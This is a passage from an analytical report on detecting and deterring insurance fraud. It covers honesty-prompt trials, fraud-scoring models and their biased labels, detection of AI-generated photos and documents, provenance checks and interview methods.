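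On average, the messages raised the share of weekly claims that reported work by 0.49 percentage points, from about 4.4% without a message, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.145). But among claims that scored in the top fifth of the range, 7.07% reported work with a message and 3.52% without one. In the top tenth of the range, the figures were 8.52% and 3.37%. The messages had no detectable effect in any of the four lower fifths.

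The pattern makes sense if the score identified people who hid their earnings. Without a message, the highest-scoring claimants reported work slightly less often than the others, although many more of them may have had work to report.

The researchers also compared the messages with each other. The table shows the share of top-band claims that reported work, calculated from the paper's estimates.

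| Message | Reported work |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Reminder that claimants must report earnings | 4.4% |
| Fraud leads to repayment and penalties | 6.1% |
| The agency verifies employment and earnings | 8.7% |
| 98 or 99 in 100 people in your county report accurately | 9.1% |
| Misreporting may affect other unemployed people | 12.7% |

Every message except the plain reminder had a significant effect in this band, which suggests that most of the people who changed their answers had not just forgotten the rule. But each estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 to 3 points, and the researchers describe this comparison as exploratory, so the order of the messages could change in another trial. Still, threatening penalties doesn't look more effective than the alternatives.

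Hauser and colleagues measured how much people disclosed, but they couldn't check whether individual answers were true because the state had audited too few of these claims. Random assignment means that the messages caused the extra disclosures, and few people probably invented earnings that would cut their own benefit. Still, some may have reported doubtful cases, such as work they had done but might never be paid for.

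The comparison within the top band is also less reliable than the average. The model recalculated the score every week, partly from claimants' behaviour on the site, so a message that changed someone's behaviour in the first week may also have changed their score in the next. The two groups in the top band may therefore not have been exactly alike. Outsiders can't inspect the model. One of the three researchers, Greene, worked for the consultancy Deloitte, which holds the copyright to the paper jointly with them.

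The sums were small. Over the three weeks, claimants in the top band saw a message 5,440 times and reported about $23,000 in extra earnings, a little over $4 per viewing. The researchers estimate that this could amount to $400,000 a year for the state if people don't get used to the messages.

A wrong score does little harm when it leads to a warning instead of an investigation. An honest claimant may wait weeks for her money if a scoring model sends her to the investigation unit, but she can read a mistaken warning in a few seconds. The insurer could therefore warn many more people than it audits.

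The trial did not test warning only high-scoring claimants, though. Everyone in the message group saw a message whatever their score, and the researchers used the scores only to compare results. If an insurer warned only high-scoring claimants, they might work out that it suspected them. That could make the warning more effective, but it would insult honest people and help fraudsters learn which answers raise the score.

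### Tax letters to people who had left out income

*You've Got Mail* (Bott, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which the Norwegian tax office sent letters to people it believed had reported too little income. The office compared tax returns for 2011 with reports from foreign tax authorities on the income that Norwegian residents earned abroad. It found 15,708 people in the trial's sample who had declared between 2,000 and 200,000 kroner too little, or roughly $350 to $35,000. They didn't know that the office had this information. It wrote to some of them shortly before the next return was due.

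A basic letter explained how to report foreign income. Other versions added an appeal to fairness or to the benefits that taxes pay for, or information meant to make people think an audit was more likely. A control group got no letter. The basic letter had some effect, but not enough to suggest that most people had misunderstood the rules. People who received a moral appeal declared almost twice as much foreign income on average as those who received the basic letter.

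The audit version persuaded more people to declare some foreign income, while the moral appeals mainly raised the amounts declared by people who would have declared something anyway. If claimants behave the same way, moral appeals might do more to reduce the padding of real losses, and the prospect of a check might do more to reduce invented losses. Nobody has tested this in insurance.

A year later, the moral appeals no longer had a statistically significant effect, but people who had received the audit letter were still more likely to declare foreign income. Bott and colleagues think the moral appeals worked only while they were fresh in people's minds, whereas the audit letter permanently raised how likely people thought they were to be caught.

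Several earlier trials had found that moral appeals had no effect, including trials on income tax in Minnesota, property tax in Argentina, church tax in Germany and television licence fees in Austria. Bott and colleagues suggest two reasons why the result in Norway was different. In some earlier trials, many people couldn't have evaded tax because someone else had already reported their income. In others, the letters arrived long before people filled in their forms.

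### When a message changes an answer

The dilution that hid the effect in the unemployment trial may also explain some of the disappointing results in insurance. Suppose 8% of all claimants would pad their claims and a warning stops a quarter of them. The share of padded claims falls from 8% to 6%, and a trial needs about 2,550 claims in each group to detect that reliably, even if the researchers can see every lie. In a group where 40% would pad, the same warning lowers the share to 30%, and about 350 claims in each group are enough. Insurers can't see every lie, so their trials need far more claims. Martuza and colleagues tested three prompts and their combinations with 5,704 customers, using indirect indicators of fraud. Their trial is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one, which would still be worthwhile because adding a line of text costs nothing.

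The prospect of a check seems to help, but the evidence for this is less clear. In a study by Green (1985) that Bacher and Blais describe, a cable television company wrote to customers who had connected themselves illegally. It set out the penalties, announced that it would check homes within two weeks and promised to forgive anyone who came forward first, and 65% of the customers did. The letter combined a penalty, a dated check and a pardon, so we can't tell which mattered most.

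An insurer could copy the pardon as well as the threat by telling applicants that they may correct earlier answers without penalty. The life insurance applicants in Oceania had to contradict an answer that, as far as they knew, the company had on file, and some smokers may have stuck to the lie because changing it looked like a confession. The insurer would have to limit the offer to the application stage, or people would lie first and correct themselves only if questioned.

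Appeals that mention no check have also worked, as in Norway and in the top band of the unemployment trial, but in both cases the recipients were dealing with a government agency that could obtain records of their income. The unemployment agency learns about wages and new jobs from employers, although with a delay. No record will show whether a boot lid already had a dent, so a claimant has less reason to believe "we verify your information" next to that question. An insurer would probably do better to name the record it will use, such as the garage's service history or the claims register. Bott and colleagues also cite laboratory evidence that people overestimate the chance of detection, which favours keeping the audit rate secret.

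The effect of repeating these messages is the least tested. Unemployment claimants saw the same message each week for at most three weeks, and Hauser and colleagues left for later research whether people get used to it. Shu and colleagues conceded in the retracted paper that signing first might stop working as it became common. The only direct measurement here is from Norway, where the effect of the moral appeals faded, but people had received only one letter.

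A warning on a claim form will be fairly new to most drivers, who claim only once every few years. Customers who renew a policy every year, or report mileage every month through an app, will soon stop reading a warning they see that often. The lasting effect of the Norwegian audit letter suggests that a warning to these customers works better if it changes what they believe about checks than if it only reminds them to be honest. That belief also depends on what happens to people who ignore the warning. The Quebec insurers threatened to prosecute everyone who padded a claim, which no insurer could afford to do, but their trial lasted only six months, too short for most claimants to learn that the insurers could not carry out the threat.

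## Tests of fraud scoring on past claims

A fraud score is meant to find the people who lie despite a warning or a promise. An insurer can test one without contacting any customers, by running it on claims it has already settled. Researchers have done this many times, but the results are hard to interpret because nobody knows for certain which of the old claims were false.

### From old files to a score

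The insurer starts with old claims labelled "false" or "honest". For each claim, it lists what it knew when it had to decide, such as the age of the policy, the amount and the customer's earlier claims. It must leave out anything it learned later, because it won't have that information for a new claim. A statistical method then finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups. Logistic regression, which Dionne and colleagues used on their European insurer's files, gives each red flag a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Boosted trees, now popular, are a long series of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it.

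A flexible method can memorize the claims it learns from and then fail on new ones. The insurer therefore sets some claims aside as held-out data and scores them only at the end. Suppose 80 of 1,000 held-out claims are false, and the insurer's cutoff leads it to refer 54 of the false claims and 37 of the honest ones. The detection rate, the share of false claims referred, is 54 out of 80, or 67.5%. The false referral rate, the share of honest claims referred, is 37 out of 920, or about 4%. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates.

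Researchers often use one number, the ROC area, to summarize how well a score performs across all possible cutoffs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A useless score has an area of 0.5, and a perfect one has an area of 1.

### Why the fraud rate matters so much

Dionne and colleagues calculated the rates of 67% and 4% for their best cutoff. The table applies them to 10,000 claims at four fraud rates.

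| Share of claims that are false | False claims referred | Honest claims referred | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 2,479 | 252 | 91% |
| 8% | 536 | 368 | 59% |
| 1% | 67 | 396 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 34 | 398 | 8% |

The score separates false claims from honest ones equally well in every row. The hit rate falls because there are fewer false claims to find, while the number of honest claims, and so of mistaken referrals, hardly changes. (The 57.8% hit rate that Dionne and colleagues report comes from unrounded rates.)

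At a fraud rate of 1%, the average referral would recover about €186 for the insurer and cost €280. To break even, the insurer would have to cut the false referral rate from 4% to about 2.4% without detecting less fraud.

The top row shows how a test can make a score look better than it is. Dionne and colleagues deliberately collected many fraud cases to learn from, so 37% of the files in their regression were false. They resampled the files to bring that share down to 8% before calculating a hit rate. A software vendor who skipped that step could truthfully report that 91% of the claims its product flagged in testing were false, but the insurer that bought it would find a far lower share. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a system that pays every claim is 99% accurate when 1% of claims are false.

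An insurer usually doesn't know how many of its claims are fraudulent. *Detecting Insurance Fraud with Isolation Forests* (Debener, Heinke and Kriebel, 2021) uses 10,174 claims that a medium-sized German motor insurer received in the first half of 2020. The insurer had identified 52 of them as fraud, about 0.5%, but it had investigated only 0.9% to 3.2% of claims, depending on the type. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry estimate that detected and undetected fraud together make up 10% of what European insurers spend on claims.

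### Only suspected claims get a verdict

Banks learn about most card fraud even without looking for it, because cardholders report payments they don't recognise. Insurance fraud, however, is "not self-revealing", as Vandervorst, Verbeke and Verdonck (2024) put it in *Data misrepresentation detection for insurance underwriting fraud prevention*. An insurer that pays a false claim normally hears nothing more about it, so the claim is recorded as honest.

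A hypothetical example shows what this does to a score. Suppose that 200 of an insurer's 10,000 claims are false, 50 of them invented thefts and 150 padded repair bills. The claims handlers distrust thefts reported soon after a policy starts, so they investigate 100 of them and find 40 that were invented. They never suspect the repair bills. A model trained on these files learns to treat early thefts as risky and repair bills as safe. In a test on held-out files, it might find 38 of every 40 labelled frauds, a detection rate of 95%. But the labels in those files miss the same kinds of fraud as the training labels, so the model has really found only 38 of every 200 false claims, or 19%.

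The next year the insurer investigates only the claims the model refers. Its new verdicts are then all about early thefts, and it trains the next version of the model on them. Handlers might once have caught an odd repair bill by luck or experience, but now nobody opens those files. Each round of training makes the insurer more confident about the same narrow group of claims.

Leaving out the claims that nobody investigated causes the opposite problem. Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007), in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims*, point out that insurers fit fraud models on audited claims, which adjusters have already heavily filtered, and then apply them to every claim. A late report may be a strong sign of fraud among claims an adjuster already found suspicious but mean very little among the rest. A model fitted this way overestimates the risk of fraud in ordinary claims,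 which harms honest customers.

### Estimating the fraud that the labels miss

Statisticians have tried to correct for bad labels without collecting new ones. In 2002, Artís, Ayuso and Guillén did this for Spanish motor claims with a model that, unlike an ordinary one, allowed for fraud among claims labelled honest. They estimated how common this was from the pattern of the labels. Roughly speaking, if even the claims with the worst combinations of flags are labelled fraudulent only 95% of the time, the model treats the other 5% as missed fraud.

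Accounts of the result differ. Ayuso and Guillén (2003) report in *El frau a l'assegurança d'automòbil* that at least 5% of paid claims showed signs of fraud, and think a fuller investigation would very probably have uncovered it. *Fraud Detection Using a Multinomial Logit Model With Missing Information*, a later paper that re-estimates the model, reports instead that 5% of fraudulent claims went undetected. For an insurer with 10,000 claims and 100 known frauds, the first version means about 495 missed frauds and the second about 5.

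Dionne and colleagues left 55 doubtful files out of their 1,000 unsuspected claims. Those files give some independent support to the larger figure, though many of the 55 customers may have been honest.

Another limit is that the method identifies missed frauds by their resemblance to known ones, so even with more data it would find none of the padded repair bills in the example above. Ayuso and Guillén accept that some frauds are too unusual for their systems to find.

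Pinquet and colleagues model the adjuster's decision to audit together with the outcome of the audit, so that the estimate of fraud accounts for which claims were chosen. Their corrected results were fairly close to those from random auditing, but they changed somewhat depending on which features the model included. An insurer that has never audited at random couldn't tell whether its own corrected estimate was accurate.

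### Looking for odd claims instead

Another option is unsupervised learning, which ignores the labels and looks for claims unlike the others. Debener and colleagues used isolation forests for this. The method picks a feature at random, such as mileage, and splits the claims at a random value. It keeps splitting until each claim is alone, and repeats the process many times. A large bill for an old car with high mileage might be alone after four splits, while an ordinary claim takes ten. Claims that need few splits on average get a high anomaly score.

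One forest used the amount claimed and the details of the car and the damage to find padding. Another used the circumstances of the accident, such as the time, the country and whether the police came, to find staged events. The scores from both forests predicted which claims the investigators later judged to be fraud, even after allowing for the insurer's existing rule-based system. They were especially useful for frauds that the rules had missed but a claims handler had spotted.

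The test itself still depended on the biased labels. All 52 frauds were cases that somebody had suspected, so the test credited the forests only for detecting frauds that a person or a rule had flagged. If they gave a high score to a false claim that nobody had investigated, the test counted it as an error.

A stronger test is to let a model choose new claims and then investigate them. Debener, Heinke and Kriebel (2023) added a field experiment to their work on past claims in *Detecting insurance fraud using supervised and unsupervised machine learning*. They conclude that supervised models, which learn from labels, did well despite the small number of labelled frauds, and that isolation forests, an unsupervised method, worked too. The two types of method found new frauds from different information, so the researchers recommend using both. The new frauds are reassuring about the labels, since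 a model that only copied old suspicions would find few new cases. But unsupervised methods look for unusual claims, so they can flag an honest customer with an unusual accident and miss a careful liar. Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues report in their review that these methods often do worse than supervised ones on fraud.

### Misrepresentation in applications

False applications are even harder to label than false claims, because most drivers never have the accident that would lead the insurer to check. Vandervorst, Verbeke and Verdonck worked without fraud labels, using 57,000 Belgian motor insurance quotes that the insurer had validated. They modelled how long the driver had held a licence from 38 facts about the car, which came from a third party. The car gives some indication of the driver's experience, since few people with thirty years' experience choose certain cheap old hatchbacks.

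For each new application, the model estimates the probability of each plausible answer. The fraud score is the total probability of the answers that would have raised the applicant's premium by at least 5%. For example, if an applicant reports 25 years of driving, but 40% of validated customers with the same car had so little experience that they paid at least 5% more than she would, her score is 40%. If the insurer changes its prices, it can recalculate every score the same day, without waiting for new fraud cases.

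The researchers scored 73,000 applications. Experts had picked out 2,500 of them as risky, mostly old cars with a middle-aged main driver who already insured another car, where the real driver might be a son or daughter. The model gave these higher scores than the rest. But nobody had confirmed fraud in any of the 2,500, so the test shows only that the model's scores agree with the experts' judgement. Both would also flag a middle-aged man who really does drive an old second car to the station. If the insurer's staff had wrongly validated many applications that hid a young driver, the model would have learned to score such applications as normal.

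### Links between people, garages and companies

Organized fraudsters reuse garages, addresses and witnesses, so a claim that looks ordinary alone may look suspicious next to the claims linked to it. Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues tested how much such links help detect misrepresentation in applications, using data from the insurer Allianz on about 1.5 million Belgian companies and their directors. They trained their models on the verdicts known at one date and tested them on later verdicts, which is closer to real use than a random split.

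For companies, adding the links raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.77 to 0.79. The gain was larger for directors, from 0.68 to 0.73, probably because the insurer knew little else about them (the model without links used only age band and gender). Three neural networks more elaborate than the new method did worse. On a public dataset of health-care providers, the links made almost no difference. Links seem to help most when the insurer has little other information about the claim or person.

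These figures cover only investigated companies, and a little over half of those in the test turned out to be frauds. Known frauds make up only 0.34% of all the companies in the data. A cutoff that detects half of the frauds and wrongly refers 10% of the honest companies would have a hit rate of about 85% among the investigated companies but under 2% among all companies in the data. The real drop would probably be smaller, because companies that nobody investigated should look less like frauds, but how much smaller can't be estimated from the published test.

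In models that link claims, the label problem in one claim also affects the scores of others. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) describes a garage with 501 claims in an insurer's network. Only ten had a verdict, six of them fraud. The garage's fraud rate is 60% if we count only claims with verdicts, or about 1% if we assume that all the others were honest. A model that puts the rate closer to 60% will send more of the garage's customers to investigators, who will find more fraud, making the garage look even more suspicious.

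One way to test fraud scoring is to simulate the claims, so that the researcher knows which are false. Campo and Antonio (2023) provide a tool for this in *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data*. Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues have published an anonymized version of their real data, which is rare in this field.

### Language models reading claim files

Much of a claim file is text that older scores couldn't use. Li, Jin and colleagues, in *Textual analysis of insurance claims with large language models*, turn claim texts into numbers and look for discrepancies by measuring how far the texts are from the categories they should match. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) uses language models to extract coded facts, such as injury severity, from medical records and adjusters' notes. A fraud score could use the same facts, though fraud detection is not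 the paper's purpose.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tested how well six models judge whole claim files. It gave them 3,780 generated motor, property and health claims and asked whether to pay and how much. The models were right about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, compared with about 97% for human experts on a sample. The best model at judging individual rules got about 95% of them right, but a claim involved about 23 rules. If errors were independent, that model would get every rule right in only about 35% of claims, close to the best observed result of 37%.

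All six models did worst at working out what had happened and what caused the loss, which is also central to most fraud investigations. They got this right in 70% to 76% of cases, compared with about 98% for the experts. The benchmark doesn't test fraud detection, because the facts in each file are true by design, and it didn't include the strongest current models. Still, an insurer that used a model of this quality to flag claims whenever the cause of loss seemed wrong would flag many honest ones.

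Tests on fraud itself are more limited, mostly because insurers can't share recordings of their customers. Akram, Htait and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue to Detection*, had a language model write honest and fraudulent calls from templates and used synthetic voices to speak them. Their system looks for reused stories and repeated voices and checks the customer's history. A model that succeeds on these calls has learned to tell the templates apart, so it may not catch real liars, who don't follow them.

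Some of the system's rules would also wrongly flag real people. The system treats more than four customers at one postcode as a warning sign, on the assumption that each household has its own postcode, but a typical British postcode covers about fifteen addresses. Akram and colleagues mention an earlier test by Bäcklund and Öhman on written claims and call transcripts. It had only modest success and too few fraud cases to learn from.

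The voice matching has better support. *DG^VoiC* (2026) reports that software could consistently group calls by the same speaker in anonymized recordings from a real call centre. This can link claims made under different names, but it would also link the claims of two elderly parents whose daughter phones on their behalf.

### A small random sample

An insurer can fix its labels directly by investigating a random sample of claims, because the verdicts then cover kinds of fraud nobody has thought of.

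An insurer gets the most new information by auditing claims that its score did not refer. On Dionne and colleagues' figures, about 454,000 of the 500,000 claims would go unreferred, and about 13,000 of those, or 2.9%, would be false. If the insurer audited 1,000 unreferred claims at random, it would find about 29 false ones. The audits would cost €280,000 and recover about €37,000, for a net cost of about €243,000, a little over 1% of the €21 million that the score was supposed to save.

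In return, the insurer could estimate its true detection rate as between about 60% and 76%, allowing for chance. That range is wide, but the biased labels in the earlier example gave an estimate of 95% when the true rate was 19%.

Twenty-nine false claims are too few to train a new model, so the insurer would have to repeat the lottery each year and pool the results. It could also sample more heavily where the score is uncertain and correct for this afterwards. For example, if it audits one in 50 of the lowest-scoring claims, it should count each fraud it finds there as 50.

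About 970 of the 1,000 people in the sample would be honest claimants investigated although nothing about their claims was suspicious, so the insurer should make the investigation quick and perhaps compensate them. A random audit will also miss padding that an engineer can't prove, so the estimate of missed fraud will be too low.

Public agencies already use random samples. The US Internal Revenue Service audits randomly chosen tax returns and uses the results to update the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits. US states investigate a random sample of unemployment payments every week to estimate how much they pay out wrongly. Insurers publish little about their fraud detection, so it is hard to tell how many do the same. Pinquet and colleagues were able to compare their results with those from random auditing, which suggests that at least one insurer has tried it. SCOR's *Predictive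 disclosure modeling* says that the reinsurer consults samples of applications checked after the policy was issued when it helps insurers find misrepresentation. Such checks correct the labels only if the insurer chooses the policies at random.

### Fraudsters who adapt, and fraud that never happens

Fraudsters change their methods, and Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues warn that models trained on old data can quickly become obsolete. This loss of accuracy over time is called drift. Changes in honest claims can also cause it, for example when rising repair prices make ordinary bills look inflated. Randomly splitting one year's claims into training and test sets will miss drift, because both sets contain the same fraud methods. Testing on later claims shows some of it, but not how fraudsters will respond to the score, because the insurer hasn't used it yet.

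Once the score is in use, the insurer can track its hit rate, but a fall may mean either that the score is missing more fraud or that it is deterring fraud. Suppose the hit rate drops from 59% to 47%. Fraudsters may have learned to avoid some flags, so that the score now detects 40% of false claims instead of 67%. The drop would be the same if the score had instead deterred some fraud, so that only 5% of claims were false instead of 8%. A random audit of 1,000 unreferred claims would distinguish the two cases, because it would find about 52 false claims in the first and about 18 in the second.

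Past claims can't show which of these will happen. The people who filed them decided whether to lie under the checks they expected at the time, and scoring their claims now can't change that. Dionne and colleagues had no data on how claimants would respond to the score, so they assumed a formula in which the fraud rate is multiplied by the share of false claims that escape audit, raised to some power. With their score, 33% escape. If the power is 1, fraud falls by 67%, and if it is 0.1, fraud falls by about 10%. Their main calculation sets it to 0, which means no deterrence. The old claims fit all three values equally well, so an insurer can find the real one only by changing its checks and seeing how many false claims people then make.

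## Tests of document, photo and interview checks

A fraud score can only use what is in the claim file, and much of that file now comes from the claimant's own phone. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, points out that insurers pay for damage to cars and homes based on submitted pictures, much as banks accept photographed cheques. AI tools have made such pictures easy to fake. How far insurers can still rely on them depends on how many claimants submit fakes and whether anyone can detect them.

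### How many claims contain AI-made evidence

The British insurer Aviva valued the suspect claims it found in 2025 at £233 million. It sees the rise in AI-made evidence, mentioned earlier, particularly in motor insurance. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* reports £86.8 million of detected fraud in 2025, up 71% on the year before, and describes altered pictures and fabricated documents as a regular occurrence. Neither insurer says how many cases involved AI.

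Admiral's examples suggest that AI is only one of several tools claimants use to produce false photo evidence. One claimant used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged. Others added damage with ordinary photo software, or sent pictures of broken luggage taken from the internet. Admiral calls many of these images amateurish, but its staff would be less likely to notice convincing ones.

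Like the industry totals, these growth figures partly reflect how hard insurers look for fraud. Admiral credits better detection for part of its 71% rise. Allianz UK's detected fraud rose by only 10.5% in the same year, to nearly £174 million, according to Insurance Age's *Allianz UK prevents almost £174m in fraud in 2025 record*.

Vendors' figures are more dramatic. Verisk, which sells fraud detection tools, surveyed 300 American claims managers for its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026). It found that 99% had come across manipulated or AI-altered documentation, and 66% believed that such fraud escapes detection often or very often. A manager who has seen one doctored invoice counts towards the 99%, so the figure does not show what share of claims is affected. The 66% figure reflects managers' opinions about undetected cases.

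Verisk also surveyed 1,000 American consumers. About 36% said they would be at least somewhat likely to strengthen a claim with a small edit that broke the insurer's rules. Only 15% thought it acceptable to edit a photo to exaggerate damage, and 11% to alter the amount on an invoice. But 52% approved of adjusting a photo's brightness so that damage shows up better. Honest claimants might well do this, so a detector that flags every edited photo would flag many of theirs.

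### People judging photos and papers

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether ordinary people can spot AI-made evidence. They collected 200 real photos of the kind people submit in disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six image generators then made a matching picture of each one. The 136 participants each judged 10 real and 10 AI-made images, knowing that some were AI-made.

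They were right about 65% of the time. They accepted 34.6% of the AI-made images as real and rejected 35.8% of the real ones. They rejected 38% of the real photos of car damage and 51% of those of receipts. Their reasons for rejecting receipts included creases, warped paper and uneven text, which are normal on a receipt carried in a pocket.

If 2% of the photos an insurer received were AI-made, reviewers as accurate as those in the car damage test would catch 14 of the 20 fakes in every 1,000 photos and wrongly suspect 372 honest claimants. Under 4% of the photos they flagged would be fake. The 2% is invented, since no insurer cited here has published a share. Claims handlers would probably suspect fewer people, because they don't expect half the photos to be fake, but they would then also miss more fakes.

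Professional experience may not help much in spotting altered documents. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, hired three people who had worked in loan processing or underwriting. Each reviewed one applicant's file of 42 to 47 bank statements, payslips and tax forms. Every document was originally genuine, but AI agents had changed the holder's name, address and identifying numbers. The reviewers knew the work was for research but not that anyone had altered the files.

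Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) mentioned a real sign of the forgery. In all 14, the sign was a mismatch between numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. Like the people who rejected real receipts, the reviewers also mistook ordinary features of the documents for signs of forgery. They thought some statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine originals looked the same.

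The study is small, and the company behind it, Scam.ai, sells fraud detection. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for the whole task, which may have made them hurry. The files included no unaltered documents, so we can't tell how often the reviewers would have wrongly suspected one. The more useful result is that they overlooked contradictory numbers, which the researchers' own checks found in 101 of the 132 files. Software can compare every account number in a file within seconds. Such a check would catch careless forgeries, but it would find nothing in the other 31 files, where the reviewers found nothing either. It would also flag honest applicants whose employer had mistyped a number.

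### Automated detectors

Tan and colleagues gave the same images to four general-purpose AI models and three specialized detectors. The table compares the participants, the four models and the best detector. The last column covers images from Gemini 3 Pro Image, the generator that fooled people most often.

| Judge | Real photos called AI-made | AI-made photos accepted as real | Accepted from the hardest generator |
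|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.8% | 34.6% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 42.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 46.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 67.8% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0% | 67.6% | 99.0% |
| Best specialized detector | 2.5% at most | 90.8% | 89.0% |

On average, the models missed 56% of the AI-made images, so a verdict of "real" is weak evidence. They never called a real photo fake, so a verdict of "AI-made" is much stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how close their true false alarm rate is to zero. Each model judged only 200 real photos, and a model with a true false alarm rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 200 right. The photos also came from public collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training. If 2% of an insurer's photos are fake, a model that catches 44% of them flags about 9 fakes per 1,000 photos. All of its flags are correct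 if it has no false alarms, but at a false alarm rate of 1.5% it also flags about 15 real photos, and fewer than 40% of its flags are correct.

Combining several models helps only to a limited extent because they often make the same mistakes. All four models missed the same 39% of the AI-made images, about four times the share expected if their mistakes had been independent. People's mistakes overlapped less with the models', so combining people and models would do better, but most people and most models were both wrong on 15% of the images.

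Since these tests, developers have released stronger models and image generators, and the three specialized detectors tested date from 2020 to 2023. The evidence on current detectors is only a little more encouraging. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated as evidence about public events, and on 638 genuine photos of related subjects. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. Cropping away the social media post around an image helped most of the specialized visual detectors but made most general-purpose models worse. An insurer should therefore test a detector on files as they arrive, including screenshots and photos compressed by messaging apps.

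Claim padding may be harder still to detect, because the photo is mostly genuine. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) finds that detectors respond to traces spread across the whole picture. In its test set, about half of the edits covered less than 5% of the image, roughly the size of a new dent in a photo of a car. Insurers seem to expect such edits to be easier to detect than deepfakes. Verisk found that 58% of the managers were very confident of detecting edits to real photos, compared with 32% for deepfakes. In the same survey, 38% complained that detection tools miss too much fraud and 35% that they raise too many false alarms.

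*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that image generators could copy the general look of an identity document but not the structural details that a forensic examiner looks for. That is some reassurance about passports, but garage invoices and typical clinic letters have no such details, so an expert has little to examine.

### Checking where the evidence came from

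The alternative to judging how a picture or document looks is to check its origin. No method of doing this establishes whether the claim itself is true. For example, the photos from the driver with the dented boot lid are genuine, but the dent may date from last winter.

With in-app capture, the driver takes photos inside the insurer's app, which does not accept saved pictures, records the time and place, and sends the images directly to the insurer. It may ask for the damage and the number plate in one shot. If the app is secure, the insurer knows which phone took the picture and when. It still has to establish that the camera was pointing at a car and not at a picture of one. For the same problem with receipts, *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) provides 497 photos of paper receipts and 804 of receipts displayed on a screen, to test software that tells them apart. Even a live photo of the car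 doesn't show when a dent appeared, and the method doesn't work for a stolen bicycle, because the owner no longer has it to photograph.

A signed provenance record does a similar job for photos taken outside the app. When a camera saves a picture, it calculates a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key, along with facts such as the time. The insurer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and calculates the code again. If anyone has changed the image since, the codes don't match. The main standard for such records is C2PA Content Credentials. A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was genuine. A missing record is almost no evidence of fraud, because many phones don't create one and some apps strip it out when people send photos.

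Some AI companies hide a watermark in the images their generators make, as Google does with SynthID. Finding one is strong evidence that software made the picture. But Tan and colleagues note that some generators add no watermark and that watermarks don't always survive later processing. The absence of a watermark is therefore not evidence that a photo is real.

Confirmation from the issuer works for documents. The insurer looks up the garage's phone number itself instead of using the one on the invoice, and asks whether the garage issued that invoice to that customer for that amount. This catches a perfect forgery as easily as a clumsy one, and Ren and colleagues recommend testing it alongside human review. For income, the equivalent is data straight from an employer, tax office or bank. Confirmation does not show whether the issuer was honest, because a genuine invoice can contain inflated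 figures. In the experiment by Tracy and Fox described earlier, garages gave higher estimates when they believed an insurer would pay, and Aviva reports that some loss assessors inflate repair costs.

The insurer can also compare new pictures with old ones. Software reduces each image to a code that changes only slightly when the image is slightly altered, then searches earlier claims for near matches. Admiral caught someone who had edited the number plate in a picture to claim twice for the same damaged car. A person still has to check any match, since an honest customer who never photographed her stolen watch might send the shop's picture of it. If there is no match, the insurer learns only that the picture is new to its files. Old photos can occasionally show that the dent was there before, if the driver claimed two years ago and the damaged boot lid is visible in the background of a photo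 from that claim.

Physical inspection is the most direct check on the age of the dent. An engineer can look for dirt or rust in the crease and compare the height of the damage with the other car's bumper. Inspection is expensive, and the price of the repair is still partly a matter of opinion afterward. It costs much less when the insurer's own repairer does the work, because someone there will look at the car anyway.

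### Interviews and voice analysis

An investigator can ask the driver when the dent appeared, but a confident answer is poor evidence. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and people whose jobs involve spotting lies did no better than anyone else. Few of these experiments involved insurance claims, and investigators can usually check answers against a file, so 54% probably understates their accuracy. The results suggest that their advantage comes from the file and not from the claimant's manner.

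Another approach is to prompt interviewees for more detail, which an honest person can recall but a liar has to invent. Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2015), in *You Cannot Hide Your Telephone Lies*, interviewed 83 people by phone about a real or invented loss, theft or damage. Half of them first heard a model statement, a recording of someone describing an unrelated event in great detail. Those who heard it said more, and the truth-tellers among them sounded more plausible than the liars. Without the recording, the two groups sounded about equally plausible.

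The result is promising for insurers because playing a recording costs almost nothing. But the experiment was small, the liars were volunteers with little at stake, and it tested only invented losses. Someone who pads a real claim can describe the collision truthfully and in detail, and needs to lie only about the amount. Written accounts are likely to be a weaker test today, since an AI assistant can supply any amount of detail.

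Voice-stress analysis looks for signs of lying in the sound of the voice rather than the words. From 2007, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested a version of it on people who phoned local councils about benefits. Software scored the calls for risk, and staff checked the claims it marked as risky. The department dropped the technique in 2010 because the trials had not produced good enough evidence that it worked.

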